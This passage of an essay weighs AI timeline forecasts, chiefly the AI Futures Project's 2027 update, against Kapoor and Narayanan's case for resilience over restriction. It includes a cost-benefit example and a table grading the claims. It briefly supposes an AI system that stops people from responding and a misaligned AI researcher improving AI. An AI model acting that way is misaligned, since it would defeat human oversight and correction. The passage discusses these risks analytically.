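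The closest precedents from the network era are Schmidt's forecast about viruses and Metcalfe's forecast of the internet's collapse. Both were right about how the harm would arise but overstated how bad it would be, because engineers repaired the damage and closed the gaps. Kapoor and Narayanan rely on this history. They note that teenagers could briefly knock leading websites offline, until better browsers, automated testing, faster patches and rewards for reporting faults restored the balance between attackers and defenders. That is fair evidence about attacks that leave defenders able to respond. It is weak evidence about an AI system that could stop people from responding, and a record of survivable disasters can't show how often unsurvivable ones happen.

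### Calm or precaution?

If forecasters are unreliable, one can ignore alarming forecasts or prepare for more outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor favour a version of the second response. Because AI's effects are hard to foresee, they want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, for example by testing the defences of hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They are wary of limits on what companies may release, because such limits restrict people who have done no harm and could permanently widen the government's powers.

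Proposals to restrict AI because of forecast harms have precedents from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put bomb-making instructions on the Internet. The government also restricted exports of encryption software. Forecasts of harm lay behind both measures. An early ban on strong encryption would have been expensive, because online banking and shopping later depended on such encryption.

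The AI Futures Project replies that being very uncertain isn't a reason to act as if safety were certain. This is right, and it applies to both camps, because a poor forecasting record means the true probability could be well above or well below the stated one.

How much the uncertainty matters depends on the cost of the precaution. Suppose a forecaster gives a one in three chance of a disaster that would cost 100 units, and a precaution would halve that chance. If the precaution costs 1 unit, it is worth buying whenever the true chance is above 2 percent (0.5 × 100 × 0.02 = 1). If it costs 10 units, the chance has to be above 20 percent. Someone who trusts the forecaster only half as much, and so puts the chance at about 17 percent, should still buy the cheap precaution but not the expensive one. Doubt about forecasters is therefore a good argument only against costly precautions. For a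 loss that nobody could recover from, 100 units may be far too low, and then even costly precautions can be worth buying.

Resilience also depends on a forecast that harms will arrive slowly enough for institutions to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been poor at this kind of work. They add that keeping powerful AI out of reach would delay its spread by only a few months, because freely available models are that far behind the best ones. If so, the case for preparing now doesn't depend on who is right about 2027.

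### Reading one forecast

The AI Futures Project's November update contains several claims that earn different amounts of trust.

| Part of the forecast | Kind of claim | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster | A measurement of the present | Moderate |
| AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers | Capability | Fairly high, if no date is attached |
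| This will likely happen in 2027 | Timing | Moderate |
| AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (35–65 percent) | Capability and timing | Lower |
| Using a misaligned AI researcher to improve AI would put people in "an extremely bad position" | Social consequence | Nobody can score it, but it works as a warning |

The measurement is uncertain because METR wouldn't be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and the share due to AI is a guess. The 2027 date rests on several methods, whose central estimates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods use data from the same company, so an error in that data would shift their estimates in the same direction.

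The group's earlier forecasts also call for caution. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* barely changed the dates, and the group felt "somewhat more confident". Even the group's most aggressive model at that time gave less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up that the group inferred in November. The group deserves credit for publishing that figure. When progress has surprised the group this year, it has been faster than expected, so the date could also be too late.

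The claim about beating top experts needs a further step. The group gives no number for "likely", but suppose it means 70 percent, and that the bigger milestone has a 50 percent chance, the middle of its range. Then in about 71 percent of the cases where the AI researcher arrives in 2027 (0.5 ÷ 0.7), AI would also have to surpass top experts in nearly every field by the end of that year. This is the runaway loop that Erdil doubts.

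The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but its authors want one. If they persuade the companies to slow down, the forecast will no longer apply and should not count as a miss. It would be awkward to check anyway, because it depends on what a company would prefer to do, which companies may not disclose. Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are easier to check. He expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

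Lifland and colleagues describe the more advanced system as able to "automate all white-collar work". Newspapers could easily turn that into a forecast that office jobs will disappear in 2028, as they did with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent figure. But the claim is about what AI could do. Whether jobs are then lost depends on employers, insurers and courts, and the record of network forecasts applies best to that step. An official deciding whether to inspect AI laboratories next spring should take the 2027 date seriously, since preparing a year early would do little harm. A college that closed its accounting course because of the same forecast would be relying on a claim that Lifland and colleagues didn't make.
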